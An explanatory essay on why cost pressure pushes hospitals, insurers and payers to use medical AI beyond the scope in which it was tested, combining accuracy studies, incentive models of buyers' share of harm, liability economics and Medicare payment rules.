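# Cheaper AI in place of human professionals: how cost pressure extends its use beyond what has been tested

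## What does it mean to use AI beyond what it was tested for?

Hospitals, health insurers and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work that doctors, nurses and other trained staff used to do alone. The software reads scans, predicts which patients will get worse, writes up consultations and helps insurers decide which treatments to pay for. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a national survey that 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, and that 73% used it to draft notes of consultations. Some of this software helps a professional do the job, and some does the job in the professional's place, which is called *substitution*. Substitution can save a buyer the most money, because an AI system often costs far less than the professional hours it replaces.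 The buyer usually knows the price before anyone knows how accurate the system will be for the buyer's intended use.

A medical AI system's accuracy depends on the task, the patients, the setting and the degree of human supervision. The specific conditions under which its accuracy was measured are its *validated scope*. This differs from its *intended use*, which the maker declares to a regulator and which can be broad even when very little testing supports it.

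A system for detecting diabetic retinopathy shows how specific a scope can be. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it is treated too late. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that reads photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without a specialist looking at the images. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and an expert reading centre graded a separate, better set for comparison. The software correctly identified 87% of the people with more than mild disease and 91% of those without it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorised it for adults aged 22 and over with diabetes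 and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. The researchers attributed the drop partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to the quality of the photographs that ordinary clinic staff take.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody should call a prediction model validated. A validation study shows only how a model performed in one place and period. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over the years. One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted about 5.6% mortality, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Surgery had improved and the patients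 had changed; nobody had misused the model. The paper's practical advice is to run a local study before using a model and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

### Four ways of leaving the scope

The clearest case is using the same system on **different patients**. A children's diabetes clinic can use the same camera to look for the same disease, but the FDA's authorisation of the eye system doesn't cover children. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) give figures from their earlier work with young patients. The software caught 85.7% of those with the disease, much as in adults. But it wrongly flagged 20.7% of those without it, compared with 9% of adults without it, a difference that a clinic could not have predicted from the adult trial.

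A hospital can also use the software on the same kind of patients but for a **different task**. Some stroke software checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery and alerts staff so that they read the suspicious scans first. A radiologist still reads every scan. An emergency doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no blockage is using this sorting tool for diagnosis. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, warned against this because a blockage may be present without an alert, some products don't examine every artery in the brain, and a missed stroke can kill. The agency wrote the letter because reports from practice suggested that some providers didn't know what the software was for.

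AI eye screening can also be used beyond what it was tested for if it replaces an appointment that checks for more than one disease. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) screened 183 Danish patients with AI in general practice and then sent them to an eye clinic. The software looks only for diabetic retinopathy, but the clinic noted something else in 96 of the patients, including cataract, possible signs of glaucoma and reduced vision.

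**Less human supervision** is harder to see from outside. AI note-taking software records a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then has to read, correct and sign. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error. *For the record*, another review, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who signs notes without reading them loses that reduction, whatever the hospital's policy is. But clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, reviewed 74 official documents relevant to these tools and found that the guidance on AI note-taking makes the clinician's review the central safeguard but doesn't specify how thorough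 the review must be or who provides the time for it. That makes it difficult to tell when a clinic has fallen below the standard.

A high volume of outputs can have the same effect without anyone deciding to supervise less. A person is still required to check each output, but there are too many to check properly. Medication alerts on hospital wards are a common example. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-report and looked at a single period, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the inattention. Even so, a test on a ward with eight alerts a shift is weak evidence about a ward with thirty.

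*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) raises the same worry about therapists who must read hundreds of AI coaching conversations. As the software improves, their job becomes watching for rare failures, which people do badly. The paper proposes sending them only the conversations most likely to need a human, but this works only if the sorting is accurate. High volume can also overwhelm people later in the process. *From model failure to system harm* describes a screening threshold that finds more disease but makes care worse, because specialists can't see all the extra patients referred to them.

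### Why accuracy does not carry over

Two numbers usually describe a diagnostic test. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends on prevalence, the share of the people taking the test who have the disease:

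positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, the rounded results of the adult eye trial.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 174 | 17 |
| Missed | 26 | 3 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
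| Wrongly flagged | 72 | 88 |
| Positive results that are right | 174 of 246 (71%) | 17 of 105 (16%) |

The software and its two error rates are the same in both columns. But when hardly anyone is ill, 9% of the healthy is far more people than 87% of the sick, and each correct referral comes with five wrong ones. Negative results become more reliable, with about 97% correct at the higher prevalence and 99.7% at the lower. Whether moving to the lower-prevalence group does damage therefore depends on what follows a positive result. A needless eye appointment takes an afternoon. If a positive result led straight to surgery, or to an insurer's refusal to pay, it would be alarming that only 16% of positive results are correct.

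Both columns have rough counterparts in practice. In the adult trial, about 24% of participants had the disease. In the Danish study, which used a different product, only 19 of 336 images showed retinopathy. Specificity there was 90.2%, almost the same as in the adult trial, but only 14 of the software's 45 positive results (31%) were correct. A test can do better than this even when the disease is rare. *CHILDSTAR*, a study of 1,274 children and young adults with diabetes in Bangladesh, used a third system, which flagged 30 of them as needing referral. Its specificity for that purpose was 98.9%, and the published figures imply that about half of the 30 flags were correct. A buyer screening for a rare disease needs a specificity about that high, and can't assume it from a trial in a different population.

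The table also understates the problem, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed when in practice they shift too. With the young patients' figures from Wolf and colleagues in the right-hand column, only about 8% of positive results are correct. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when the count included patients whose photograph was missing or unreadable. Some models also measure the wrong thing. Van Calster and colleagues describe one that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, symptoms and other traits, and also in things like the scanner model and the urgency of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from how the hospital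 handled patients, which doesn't help in a hospital that handles them differently.

### Unmeasured use and harmful use

A system may still work well outside its validated scope, but nobody has measured how well it works there, so neither the buyer nor the patient can tell.

Using AI beyond what it was tested for can go well, as it did in a trial by Wolf and colleagues. They randomly assigned 164 diabetes patients aged 8 to 21 to either an immediate AI eye exam or a referral to an eye specialist, with some education about why the exam mattered. Within six months, 100% of the first group had had an exam, against 22% of the second. The AI flagged 25 of its 81 patients. Judged against a retina specialist's reading of the same images, it missed no one, and the reported specificity implies that 15 of the 25 were false alarms. That is a lot of false alarms, but the AI exam is probably still better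 than a specialist exam that nearly four in five patients don't get. This use remains outside the FDA's authorisation, but the trial provides some evidence of how well it works.

In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2024) argues that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest. He adds that some systems may reach underserved people only through use far beyond what their labels cover, a result he thinks is worth celebrating. He also warns that designers assume a well-trained person will have time to check the AI's output, when the person actually checking it may have neither the training nor the time. These two points are in tension, because places short of experts are also short of people who can check the AI.

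*Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* compares using AI beyond what it was tested for to off-label prescribing, where doctors use a drug for something its regulator never approved. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a doctor prescribes off-label to one patient at a time and can stop, whereas a hospital or insurer that uses software for untested purposes may apply it to everyone at once.

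It is often hard to find out what an AI tool has been tested for. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. It found a clinical performance study reported for 56% of them, an explicit statement that there had been none for 24%, and neither for the rest. Fewer than a quarter of the devices with a study had results by age group. Hospitals could fill the gap with their own tests, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked accuracy locally. That figure may overstate how many models are tested, because ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health information technology, reported that fewer hospitals evaluate all or most of their models than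 evaluate some.

### Who chooses, who pays and who bears the error

Five parties are involved. The *vendor* makes and sells the system. The *purchaser*, typically a hospital, insurer, employer or public agency, chooses and pays for it. The *clinician* works with the output and often signs off on it. The *payer*, an insurer or public programme, pays for the care. The *patient* goes without care if the system misses something or wrongly advises against paying, and seldom had any say in the purchase. In the children's eye clinic, the hospital would buy the software, an insurer would pay for the exam, and a child would lose sight if both the software and the clinician missed the disease. Sometimes one organisation holds two of these roles. For example, an insurer that buys software to review claims is both purchaser and payer.

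KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation, explains the terms used in payers' reviews of medical care. *Utilization review* is a payer's check on whether care is medically necessary and covered. When the check comes before the care, it is called *prior authorization*, and the patient waits while the payer considers the doctor's request. A patient who gets a refusal can *appeal* by asking the payer to reconsider and, under private insurance, then asking an independent reviewer. Insurers now use AI in this work, and doctors and patients use it to write the requests and appeals.

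How the doctor or the plan is paid also matters. Under *fee-for-service*, the payer pays for each service, so the provider earns more by delivering more care. Under *capitation*, the payer pays a fixed sum per person regardless of how much care that person needs, so whoever holds the sum gains by spending less of it.

American public health insurance for people over 65, and for some disabled people, comes in both forms. In *traditional Medicare*, the government is the insurer and mostly pays fee-for-service, though technology companies now carry out prior authorization for certain services in a six-state pilot. In *Medicare Advantage*, the government pays private plans a set amount per member to provide Medicare benefits. The plan decides which requests for care to approve and, within limits, keeps what it doesn't spend.

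## Why would a buyer choose a cheaper system without knowing how accurate it is?

A buyer who replaces a professional with software saves money on every case but accepts any extra mistakes the software makes. The buyer can gain even when the total harm from those mistakes far exceeds the savings, because most of the harm falls on other people.

Write c_H for what the buyer pays a human professional per case, and c_A for what it pays to have the AI do the work. The professional gets a share e_H of cases wrong, the AI gets a share e_A wrong, and each error does harm worth L dollars. The buyer bears only a share s of that harm. When a hospital misses a cancer, the patient suffers first, and the hospital pays only if somebody discovers the miss, traces it back and wins compensation. So a case costs the buyer c_H + s × L × e_H with the professional and c_A + s × L × e_A with the AI. The buyer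 gains by switching when

c_H − c_A > s × L × (e_A − e_H)

The left side is the saving, and the right side is the part of the added harm that the buyer bears. Society as a whole, including the buyer, bears all of the harm, so it gains from the switch only if the inequality also holds with s = 1.

In a made-up example, a professional charges $40 to read a scan and misreads 2% of scans, while software costs $4 a scan and misreads 3%. Each error does $20,000 of harm. The software saves $36 a scan, but its one extra error per hundred scans adds an average of $200 of harm to each scan.

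| Per scan | Buyer who bears a tenth of the harm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved | $36 | $36 |
| Added harm | $20 | $200 |
| Result of switching | $16 gain | $164 loss |

A buyer will switch to the software if it bears less than 18% of the added cost of errors, which is the break-even share ($36 ÷ $200). Over 100,000 scans, the buyer in the table gains $1.6 million and everyone else loses $18 million. This buyer would accept any error rate below 3.8%, although society should accept the software only if the rate is below 2.18%.

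A cheaper, slightly worse system can still be a good choice. If an error did $2,000 of harm instead of $20,000, the added harm would be $20 per scan, and society would gain $16 per scan by switching. In plenty of hospital clerical work, errors probably do little enough harm that switching is worthwhile.

The cost of the AI has to include the human time it still needs, which buyers may be tempted to leave out. Suppose a clinician has to check each output, which takes $15 of her time and catches all the extra errors. The saving shrinks to $21, but the added harm disappears, so the buyer and society both gain. A buyer who bears a tenth of the harm will pay for the check, because it costs $15 and spares the buyer $20. A buyer who bears less than 7.5% of the harm saves money by skipping it.

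### When nobody knows the error rate

A buyer knows the price at the time of purchase but learns the error rate in the new use months or years later, or never, because a patient whom the software has wrongly cleared goes home looking just like one it has rightly cleared.

A buyer who thinks the AI is equally likely to err in 1% or 5% of cases expects an error rate of 3%, and makes the same calculation as if the rate were known to be 3%. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour the cheaper system, but it does mean the buyer must also decide whether to pay to find out the actual error rate.

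| Result of switching, per case | AI errs in 1% of cases | AI errs in 5% of cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who bears a tenth of the harm | $56 gain | $24 loss | $16 gain |
| Society | $236 gain | $564 loss | $164 loss |

A study that revealed the true rate before purchase would let this buyer avoid the bad system. That would raise the buyer's expected gain from $16 a case to $28, so the buyer would find the study worth up to $12 a case. Society would do best to keep the professional if there were no study, but could expect to gain $118 a case if there were one. A study that cost $50 a case, spread over all the cases the system will handle, would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the buyer.

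A buyer that bears less than 6% of the harm would buy the system even at a 5% error rate. The study is worth nothing to that buyer, because no finding could change its decision. This is probably the most direct reason a sensible buyer might not know how accurate its system is. Vendors also have little reason to pay for the study if their customers wouldn't pay more for a system that passed.

The buyer's share of the loss, s, also falls when errors are discovered late or never. If half of all errors come to light, investigators trace two-fifths of those to the buyer, and compensation covers half the loss, the buyer's share is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

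### Why the buyer's share is small

Economists studying other markets have worked out several reasons for a low s. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) studies *credence goods*, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In its model, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one and can't tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes both. Afterwards the customer learns only whether the problem has gone away.

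Either *verifiability* or *liability* can keep the seller honest. Verifiability means that the customer can see and prove which treatment the seller provided. Liability means that the seller can't get away with giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needed the expensive one. If either holds, and if customers are all alike and stay with the expert who examined them, sellers profit most by setting prices that leave them no reason to cheat. If neither holds, every seller gives everyone the cheap treatment. Customers foresee this, so the market collapses unless the cheap treatment is likely enough to be the right one for them to pay for it.

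Dulleck and Kerschbamer think medicine often fails both tests. Patients may be under anaesthetic or lack the training to know what the doctor did. A bad outcome is also weak evidence of bad treatment, because good treatments fail too. They suggest that the Hippocratic oath may substitute for liability for an individual physician but not for a profit-seeking institution. The buyers of AI are mostly institutions. They add in a footnote that if customers couldn't even verify that they had been treated, sellers would provide no treatment. A doctor who signs AI-written notes without reading them comes close to doing this.

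The model doesn't fit AI perfectly. Its sellers know what the customer needs and withhold it, whereas a hospital that buys untested software may not know it is giving worse care. The result can be the same even if the hospital is honest.

Even a hospital that cared about every error would have to act through managers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer rewards the measurable duty, employees put less effort into the others. Their opening example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They show that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer can measure one duty well. The harder it is to measure the competing duties, the weaker the case for rewarding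 that one.

A department head is in the same position as those teachers if her accounts show a $36 saving on every scan but leave out missed diagnoses. Her own s is close to zero, whatever the hospital's is. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the hospital could reward savings less or use rules to limit her choices. They also find that an employer should split work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. For an AI purchase, that suggests having someone whose budget doesn't gain from the purchase judge the system's accuracy.

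Contractors bear an even smaller share of the lost quality. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a firm. No contract can list everything that makes a service good, so the firm can cut costs in ways that lower quality without breaking its terms. It keeps looking for savings until another hour of looking would save no more than the hour costs. It would be better for society if the firm stopped sooner, once the saving minus the lost quality no longer covered the cost of the hour. The firm continues past that point because it bears none of the lost quality, so s is zero for anything the contract leaves out. For example, if a state agency pays a company to review benefit claims under a contract that sets the price and deadline but not who or what must read the file, the company can have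 software read it.

In Hart and colleagues' model, contracting out always lowers costs, but quality can rise or fall. It can rise because a contractor can sell improvements to the government, which gives it at least as strong a reason as a public employee to find them. However, they assume that no cost cut does more harm than it saves. They mention cases like the software in the worked example, which does $200 of harm to save $36, but deliberately leave them out of the model. Contracting out should do worse in such cases than in their published results, since nobody in a well-run public service would approve the cut.

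The law can raise s by making whoever caused the harm pay for it, but only up to what they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, and so takes too many risks and too little care. Suppose a software vendor with $5 million promises to cover a hospital's losses from AI errors. If its system handles 100,000 cases and makes one extra error per hundred, at $20,000 of harm each, the 1,000 extra errors cause $20 million of harm. The vendor can pay for at most a quarter of that. The problem is worse with software than with individual doctors, because one flaw can produce the same mistake at every customer, and all the claims then arrive together.

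How much a lack of assets matters depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, Shavell finds that firms with few enough assets take no care. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, so even one that couldn't cover the full harm has a strong reason to be careful. But a careful firm then has no reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does, so a hospital that took proper care in buying AI could still use it too widely. A negligence rule also requires the court to know what proper care is, which is hard for a use that nobody has tested.

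The obvious fix, compulsory insurance, improves care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and reduces it when they can't, according to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005). It may also shut out firms that have few assets but worthwhile products. An insurer can easily confirm that a clinic owns a particular camera, but it's much harder to confirm that the clinic's doctors really read what the AI produces.

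All of these theories concern the right side of the purchase condition. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo focus more on the left side, the saving. They use the term *so-so technologies* for automation that replaces workers without doing the job much better or much more cheaply. In a World Economic Forum article (2020), Acemoglu describes these as devices that cut a firm's costs a little and leave productivity about the same. The article's example is the self-checkout till, where the shop pays fewer cashiers because customers do the scanning. Some of what a firm records as a saving is work it has moved onto people it doesn't pay. An AI phone line that leaves patients to describe and sort their own symptoms could do the same.

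The purchase condition leaves out displaced workers. It treats the professional's $40 as a pure cost, which is right only if she can find other work of about the same value. Medical staff are scarce enough in many places that she probably can, but she might not if a whole occupation lost its work at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, a shortage of new tasks for people, and slow productivity growth.

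### The case for buying anyway

Professionals also make mistakes, possibly more often than the 2% in the example. Dranove and Garthwaite (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, write that physicians often misdiagnose. They cite research in which doctors undertreated people who were quite ill and overtreated people who were largely healthy. They also say that substandard care may cause more than 100,000 unnecessary deaths a year in the United States. Professionals don't always act in the patient's interest, either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative.

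This reply implies a higher e_H, the professional's error rate. If the professional gets 5% of scans wrong and the software 3%, the software prevents $400 of harm per scan as well as saving $36. The right side of the condition is then negative, so the buyer's share of the harm, s, no longer affects the choice. A low s also makes buyers turn down good systems. Suppose an AI cost $60 more per scan than the professional and cut errors from 2% to 1%. Society would gain $140 per scan, but a buyer who bore a tenth of the harm would save only $20 by paying the extra $60, and would refuse.

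*Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, turns this reply into a rule. It proposes that regulators shouldn't require a clinician's involvement once an AI system is at least as accurate as the average clinician at the same task, adds no health risk, and explains its results well enough for a patient to act on them without help. A system that met the first two conditions in the buyer's own setting would be a good purchase at any s. But the clinicians it replaces may be better than average, so a hospital with unusually good radiologists could buy a system that meets the standard and still become less accurate. The rule also depends on someone measuring the system's accuracy, and a buyer with a low s has little reason to pay for that.

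Sometimes no professional is available, so the alternative to the AI is no care at all. That alternative costs nothing, and its error rate is the share of people who come to harm when nobody looks. If that share is 10% and the AI brings it down to 3%, a $4 reading prevents $1,400 of harm on average. Even a buyer who bore only 1% of the harm would avoid $14 of it, which is more than the price of the reading. The trial of eye exams for young people with diabetes comes close to this case, since only 22% of the patients referred to a specialist had an exam within six months. I find this the most convincing argument for substitution, but it applies only where no professional would have been available anyway, so a hospital that dismisses its radiologists can't use it.

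Cost is one reason professionals are unavailable. The United States spent $13,493 per person on health care in 2022, according to Paragon Health Institute, and software can serve an extra patient for very little. A clinic short of money might also use each dollar saved to provide care worth more than a dollar, which would raise the left side of the condition. In the worked example, though, each saved dollar would have to buy care worth more than five dollars to make up for the added errors. Paragon concedes that savings on labour often won't reach patients, because insurers set payment rates in advance and seldom lower them when a provider becomes more efficient.

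Waiting for proof also has a cost. If the uncertain AI from the earlier table turns out to err in only 1% of cases, every case the professional handles during a study costs society $236 more than using the AI would. If it turns out to err in 5%, every such case saves society $564. Society should therefore use the AI during the study only if the chance that its error rate is 1% is above about 70%. Anyone that confident in a system has a fair argument for starting now. But a buyer who bears a tenth of the harm needs a chance of only 30%, so between 30% and 70%, this buyer will go ahead when waiting would be better for society.

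Where a professional is still doing the work, a buyer can also run the software silently alongside her and compare the results. This adds only $4 a case, or $20,000 over 5,000 cases, plus an expert's time to settle disagreements. The larger cost is the delay of $180,000 in savings. Bob Wachter, a physician who is cautiously optimistic about AI, described its rapid rise in health care to Walker and Gorenstein (2026), in *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, as "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine", but people can learn from that experiment only if somebody records the results.

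Reputation and competition would raise s if they punished careless buyers, but they may not do so reliably. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that concern for reputation may keep sellers honest where the law can't, though they also cite models in which it makes things worse. Hart and colleagues show that competition gives a private supplier exactly the right incentives if customers can judge quality, but they call this "probably the wrong assumption for health". When patients can't see accuracy, hospitals and insurers compete on what patients can see, including price. A hospital that keeps its professionals then has to match a rival whose costs are $36 a scan lower, so competition adds to the pressure to switch.

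### What purchasers have done

The theories predict which way buyers will lean, but not how far. No one who proposed them measured how hospitals or insurers trade price against accuracy when they buy AI, so the 10% share in the example is a guess, and real shares must vary a good deal between purchasers. Dranove and Garthwaite think it is unclear how buyers will adopt these systems without a body to set standards, particularly if the systems differ only slightly in accuracy and liability law stays unsettled. In the survey of hospitals using predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy locally, which implies that a large minority had not, though the survey doesn't show whether cost was the reason.

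An earlier example involved much simpler software. American employers were complaining about the cost of health benefits, and insurers responded by hiring outside companies to carry out utilization review. Dranove and Garthwaite describe how one of the largest, Interqual, worked. A nurse typed in the patient's clinical details, and an algorithm checked whether the illness was severe enough, and the planned care intensive enough, to justify a hospital stay. If the case failed either test, Interqual wouldn't authorise payment unless the physician could justify the stay further. Doctors objected that they couldn't see how the algorithm worked, and that it ignored things they knew about the patient, such as how she had responded to earlier treatment or whether she had help at home. In a survey from the late 1990s, 60% of physicians reported serious problems with outside reviews and limits on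 their decisions.

Insurers had bought these services to save money, but researchers then did not find consistent savings. Many states passed laws exposing insurers to malpractice rules, which raised s directly, and Congress considered going further. According to Dranove and Garthwaite, by the early 2000s insurers had stopped threatening to withhold payment and used the reviews only to inform doctors. So buyers can face discipline, at least for a time, though insurers are again refusing care through prior authorization. The discipline in the 1990s came partly because patients and doctors knew about each refusal and could complain to a politician, whereas a patient whose scan the software has misread doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

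## How do payers' rules push doctors and hospitals towards AI or away from it?

In the worked example, the buyer kept the $36 saved on each scan. Whether a doctor or hospital keeps that saving depends on the payer. If an insurer pays only for scans that a radiologist has read, a hospital that drops the radiologist saves her wages but loses the fee.

### What people mean by a mandate

People use the word *mandate* for three different kinds of rule. A payer could require AI in place of a professional. It could pay so little for a service that only a provider using AI can afford to offer it. Or it could refuse to pay for care until the request has gone through an AI-assisted review.

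Payers rarely require doctors and hospitals to replace a professional with AI, and there seems to be no clear example in American health care in 2026. Some payers do set low rates that favour AI. The best example is ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a voluntary ten-year programme that traditional Medicare started in July 2026. Participants manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare, lets them do this in person, virtually or asynchronously.

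Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, a participant can earn at most $360 per patient for the first year of managing early heart and metabolic conditions, $420 if the disease is established, and $180 for either joint and muscle pain or mental health. The rates halve after the first year, except for pain, which is paid for one year only. Drugs, laboratory tests and scans are paid for separately. If a clinician's time costs $120 an hour, $360 pays for three hours a year, and the $90 for a second year of treating depression pays for 45 minutes.

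The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on paying for AI in May 2026. The resulting report, *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), says ACCESS "does not require AI use" but that its low rates give participants a strong incentive to automate. Empirical Health, a health-testing company, goes further, saying organisations "have to use AI" at these prices. Organisations can also stay out of ACCESS, and Healthcare Economist (2026), a health policy blog, reports industry concern that the rates are too low for many to join. More than 150 organisations have joined so far. The pressure could grow, because health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028.

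Participants in ACCESS can lose money for providing bad care, which was not true of most of the purchases in the last section. Medicare withholds half of its payment until the end of the year, and pays it in full only if at least half of a participant's patients meet all their health targets. It can also cut the payment if too many patients go elsewhere for the same care. But a participant could still earn the full amount if nearly half its patients missed a target. The blood pressure target is a systolic reading below 130, or a drop of 15 points, with no lower limit, so software could meet it even if it overmedicated people until they were dizzy.

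Medicare's ordinary fees are also falling, though too slowly to force doctors or hospitals to turn to AI. MSMS's *CMS Finalizes 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Rule*, a notice from Michigan's medical society, describes a 2.5% cut, called an "efficiency adjustment", to the physician-work part of many fees, including radiologists'. The cut is based on the assumption that doctors get faster over time, but it also applies to those who haven't. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the dollar amount Medicare multiplies by each service's score to set the fee will fall by 2.3% for 2027, from $33.40 to $32.63.

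AI-assisted review is the most common of the three rules. Medicare uses it in a six-state pilot, and private insurers use it too. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over software that predicts how long someone will need rehabilitation. UnitedHealth denies using its tool, nH Predict, in coverage decisions. Doctors facing such a review don't have to use AI themselves.

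### Who keeps the saving on a scan

Suppose a payer pays $50 for each scan read. As before, a professional costs $40 a scan, and software that reads alone costs $4. When the professional uses the software as an aid, her reading time halves, so the two together cost $24.

In this example, a fee-for-service payer pays the $50 only if a clinician reads the scan. Under capitation, the provider's fixed budget includes $50 for the scan, whoever reads it. *Shared savings* falls between the two. The provider bills for each service as usual, but if its patients cost less over the year than the payer expected, it also receives part of the difference, here half. In the United States, groups of doctors and hospitals that accept such deals are called accountable care organizations (ACOs).

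| Provider's profit per scan | Professional alone | Professional with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $10 | $26 | $4 loss |
| Shared savings | $10 | $26 | $21 |
| Capitation | $10 | $26 | $46 |

When AI helps a professional, the provider keeps the whole $16 saving under fee-for-service, capitation and shared savings, because the payer still pays $50. When AI works alone, the total saving is $36, and who gets it depends on the payment system. Under fee-for-service, the payer stops paying the $50 and the provider loses $14, so it has no reason to switch. Under capitation, the provider keeps all $36 until the payer lowers the fixed sum. Under shared savings, the provider gains $11 by replacing the professional but $16 by giving her the software. It would earn more by replacing her only if it received over 60% of the payer's $50 saving.

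A fee tied to a clinician's work favours using AI to assist the clinician, while a fixed budget favours using it as a replacement. If the fee depends on the clinician's time, it can discourage even AI that only assists. HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who bills by time and whose visits shrink from 30 minutes to 15. Her income drops unless she can fill the gap with other patients. Sharif Vakili, the Stanford physician who led the analysis behind the article, says clinical AI "takes away your easy visits".

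Payment rules also affect which errors cost a provider money. A false alarm leads to another scan or appointment, which earns the provider another fee under fee-for-service but comes out of its own budget under capitation. A missed cancer may be expensive to treat later, but by then the patient may have moved to another plan. So a capitated provider has more reason to check how often its software raises false alarms than to check what it misses.

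PHTI notes that most providers have contracts with several payers, each with its own rules, so it is impractical to redesign care only for patients whose care is paid for from a fixed budget. A Medicare Advantage plan, whose own income is fixed, may still pay its doctors for each service. The doctors then benefit if scans become cheaper to read, while the plan saves mainly by approving fewer scans, which gives it a reason to buy review software.

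### Paying for the AI itself

The fee-for-service row changes if the payer sets a fee for AI working alone. In the United States, this usually requires a Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) code, the five-digit number a provider uses to tell a payer which service it delivered. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on medical payment, commercial discussions of medical AI often begin with whether a code exists, whether Medicare will pay separately and at what rate, rather than with how accurately the software detects disease.

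Code 92229, introduced in 2021, was the first CPT code for autonomous AI. It covers a retinal photograph that software analyses on the spot without a specialist. Medicare first set a national price in 2022, at about $45, none of which pays for a physician's work. The code covers retinal disease in general, so only the FDA's authorisation or the payer's own coverage policy can limit a product's use to the diseases and patients in which it has been tested. Competing products share the code, so a company that paid for a better accuracy study or made a more accurate product wouldn't earn a higher fee.

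Medicare has paid hospitals roughly $950 for software that uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow. A physician still reads the scan and bills for it, so the software's fee is added to the physician's. The eye software's price is a twentieth of that, even though it can replace a specialist's reading. The heart software may well be worth the money if it spares patients an invasive test, but much of the gap comes from the different ways Medicare prices doctors' services and hospital technology.

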